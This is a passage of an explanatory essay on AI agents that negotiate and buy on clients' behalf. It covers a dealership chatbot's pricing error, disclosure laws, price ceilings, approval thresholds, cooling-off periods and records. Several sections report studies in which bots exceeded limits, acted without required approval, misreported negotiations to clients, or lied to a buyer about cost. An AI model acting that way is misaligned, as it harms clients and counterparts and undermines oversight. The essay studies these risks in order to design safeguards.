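The case would have helped Giacomelli less than these reports suggest. Air Canada lost because it had carelessly given a customer false information, not because its chatbot had made a contract. Damages for false information normally cover what the customer lost by relying on it, which for Giacomelli might have been little more than an afternoon's time. If he had a contract, he could have claimed the difference between the agreed price and the car's value, which was more than $7,000. The ruling also came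 from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind other courts.

### Must a bot say that it is a bot?

Quinn never told Giacomelli that it was an AI, according to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026). Giacomelli told CBC that he felt embarrassed and angry to have been negotiating with one. If he had known, he might have asked a person to confirm the price before he relied on it.

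California's bot law, in force since July 2019, would probably not have covered him even if he had lived there. It bans using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity, but only if the bot's user intends to deceive them about the content of the messages to promote a sale or influence a vote. A dealer that simply doesn't mention that Quinn is a bot may not have that intent. The law also defines "online" in terms of public websites and apps, which may leave out text messages. Under a stricter law Maine adopted in 2025, a business must tell consumers they are dealing with a chatbot whenever a reasonable person might take it for a human, even if the business doesn't intend to deceive them.

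Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers to design chatbots that disclose to people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is already obvious. The duty protects only people, so when a shopper's bot bargains with a shop's bot, neither has to identify itself to the other.

Disclosure can also help the firm, because a customer who reads that Quinn is a bot and that staff must confirm every price will find it hard to argue that he had a deal. Shadbolt said that BMW Toronto now plans to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to let only employees make buy-back offers.

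### Limits in the software

A client usually has to answer for her bot's deals, so she has good reason to limit what it can agree to. The limit has to apply before the bot sends a message. Once Quinn had sent its offer, the dealer needed a legal excuse to withdraw it.

The simplest restriction is a price ceiling in ordinary code, which blocks any offer or acceptance above a set figure. Fairly good evidence suggests that this is safer than instructing the bot to stay within a limit. In some of Bergemann and colleagues' negotiations, GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum even though it had been clearly told not to. Code that compared the price with the minimum would have blocked those sales, and the check takes almost no time. Liu's bots also acted without the approval they needed in 2% to 23% of negotiations, depending on the model.

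A ceiling works only if it is based on the right number. If an employee enters the loan balance as the dealer's price, the code will approve an offer of $27,162.79. Checking the entry against another source, such as a used-car price guide, would have caught the error. The ceiling also has to depend on the other terms. The desk's buyer will pay up to $80 for delivery next week, but same-day delivery is worth an extra $15 to him. A flat ceiling of $80 would block an $85 purchase with same-day delivery, even though that purchase would leave him $10 better off.

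### Asking before large deals

A client can also require her approval for any deal above a certain sum. Suppose her bots make 1,000 purchases a year for her small business: 900 at $40, 90 at $400 and 10 at $4,000. If each approval takes two minutes, the choice looks like this:

| She approves | Approvals a year | Time | Share of spending she checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases over $1,000 | 10 | 20 minutes | 36% |
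| Purchases over $100 | 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 68% |
| Every purchase | 1,000 | 33 hours | 100% |

Purchases small enough to skip approval also need a limit on their total. Otherwise a faulty bot could buy the same $40 item hundreds of times.

The right threshold depends on how often the bot makes mistakes. Suppose 2% of its deals are bad, a bad deal costs the client a quarter of the price, and she would spot every bad deal she checked. Checking then saves her 0.5% of the price on average. If a check takes two minutes and that time is worth $1 to her, she should check purchases above $200. If she would spot only half of the bad deals, the threshold rises to $400.

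She may also lose the deal while the bot waits for her approval. Suppose 5% of sellers find another buyer while she decides, and a good deal is worth 10% of the price to her. The delay then costs her about 0.5% of the price on average, which cancels the benefit of checking, however expensive the purchase. Approval therefore makes more sense for a software contract, which the vendor can sell to any number of customers, than for a second-hand desk, which someone else may buy within the hour.

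There is little direct evidence about how well people would check a bot's account of a deal. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, bots misreported negotiations most when they needed the client's consent, but another language model played the client. As a precaution, software could show the client the recorded price and terms, so that she doesn't have to rely on the bot's description. The bot could still recommend accepting, but she could compare its account with the record.

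Competition may push clients to stop approving their bots' deals, because a buyer who takes an hour to approve a desk will keep losing desks to buyers who don't check. Anthropic points out that existing institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough, and expects some to end up with no people in them if agents are faster or cheaper.

### Cancelling afterwards

A cooling-off period lets the bot close a deal at once while the client can still cancel it. The law already provides one for some purchases. Consumers in the European Union can generally return goods they buy online from a business within 14 days without giving a reason. The comparable federal rule in the United States gives buyers three days, but it mainly covers sales at home or in temporary places such as hotel rooms, and it doesn't cover online purchases. Neither rule would have helped BMW Toronto, because it was a business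 buying from a consumer.

A cooling-off period could have saved the employee in Project Deal from ending up with two identical snowboards, but it burdens the other party. If the period is two weeks, a person selling a desk has to keep it that long without knowing whether the sale will stand, so she may want a higher price or prefer a buyer who can't cancel.

Bots could make this much worse, because they can agree to ten deals as easily as one. A client looking for a flat might have her bot accept ten and cancel nine, leaving nine landlords with empty flats. A $50 cancellation fee would discourage this, but a client would still cancel a purchase that overcharged her by $400. There is almost no evidence on how clients of bots would use a right to cancel, and the right doesn't help a client who doesn't notice a bad deal.

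### Keeping a record

Records make it easier to prove what the two sides said, though they don't stop a bad deal. Giacomelli could show CBC his texts with Quinn. Without them, it would have been his word against the dealer's. A record should contain every offer, the exact terms of the deal, and the version of the model and instructions in use. The software should save these itself, which takes almost no time, because a bot's own summary may be wrong.

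But records can also hurt the client. They may contain the most she would pay, which would help the counterpart in the next negotiation. They may also prove that her bot lied. In Erdogan and colleagues' experiment, for example, Claude Sonnet 5's private explanation contradicted what it had told the buyer about its cost. If a real seller's bot did that, a buyer who sued could ask the court to order the seller to hand over the explanation, and a seller who had deleted it to prevent this could be in worse trouble.

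### What lawyers could teach a bot

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its bots should negotiate. Two people familiar with the company's thinking said it wanted to learn how lawyers look after a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic declined to comment. The work also covers "negotiation norms" for bots that meet other bots with conflicting goals. Parekh (2026), in *‘The Art of the AI Deal’*, expects other AI companies to do the same.

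Lawyers already have an answer to one of Anthropic's questions, how often to check with the client. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the client decides whether to settle a case. A lawyer who receives an offer must tell the client promptly, unless the client has already said whether such an offer would be acceptable or has authorised the lawyer to decide. Liu's test gave bots nearly the same instructions, but a lawyer who ignores the rule can lose the right to practise.

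Lawyers are less useful as a model of fairness. The model rules require them to be honest about material facts, but not to get the other side a good deal. If Anthropic wants its bots to consider the counterpart's interests, it will be holding them to a higher standard than the rules set for lawyers, and some clients may object.

Project Swap suggests that clients might lose little if their bots also consider other people's interests. Half of the bots for its 201 participants were told to be ruthless, while the others were told to serve their own participant but also to try to get everyone a book they liked. According to Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, the ruthless bots did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using Opus instead of Haiku made six times as much difference. However, these bots were trading books among colleagues, and strangers might take more advantage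 of a considerate bot.

Anthropic is also considering how far its bots should distrust others, and reportedly wants them to be sceptical without becoming paranoid. Suppose the seller of the desk claims to have an offer of $75. The buyer's bot can pay $76, which gives its client a surplus of $4, or repeat its offer of $62. If the claim is false, the seller will accept $62 and the client gains $18. If it is true, the client loses the desk. The bot should pay $76 only if it thinks the claim is more than 78% likely to be true. A paranoid bot would sometimes lose a desk its client wanted, and a trusting one would pay $76 whenever a seller invented an offer.

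### A signed statement of the task

Anthropic has also explored having the client sign a document that confirms the bot's task and the rules it must follow, according to a person close to the company. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney, in which one person authorises another to act for them.

Letting counterparts read the document could solve part of the problem of apparent authority. A seller who has seen that a bot can't spend more than $500 without approval can hardly claim to have believed it could spend $900. But a document that states the client's real price limit gives away her reservation value. The desk's buyer could instead publish a general limit of $500 and keep his $80 limit in his own software. The seller would also need a way to check that the document was genuine, such as a digital signature, because a bot can lie about its authority just as it can about a rival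 offer.

Colliander reports that the Project Swap researchers compare bots with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients and pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that bots may need similar certification, along with a test of whether a bot has understood its client. The second test seems at least as important, because a certified model could negotiate very well and still try to get the wrong book for its client.

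### How much authority should a bot have?

The best argument for wide authority is that many deals are worth making only if nobody has to spend time on them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to dramatically reduce the cost of finding and making deals, and say users weigh the quality of decisions against the effort they save. A client may sensibly accept a slightly worse price for something she would otherwise not have bothered to negotiate. In Project Deal, where no one approved the deals, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service, according to Anthropic. But they had little to lose, and each made so few deals that approving them wouldn't have taken long.

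The case for limiting a bot's authority is strongest when a single mistake would be expensive. Pei, one of the researchers behind *The Automated but Risky Game*, told Stanford HAI that language-model agents "are not that trustworthy in a lot of high-stakes tasks". The stakes also depend on the client. Carscoops notes that a car dealer can absorb a mistake of several thousand dollars, but most of its customers can't.

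A client can give a bot more authority over some purchases than others, and widen it as evidence accumulates. Suppose she carefully checks 100 of her bot's $40 purchases, at a cost of $1 each, and finds nothing wrong. She can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such purchases are bad. If a bad one costs her a quarter of the price, she should lose at most 30 cents per purchase on average. That is less than the cost of checking, so she can let the bot make these purchases without her approval. She should keep checking $4,000 purchases, because even at the same error rate she could lose an average of $30 on each. If the vendor replaces the model behind the bot, she should start counting again.
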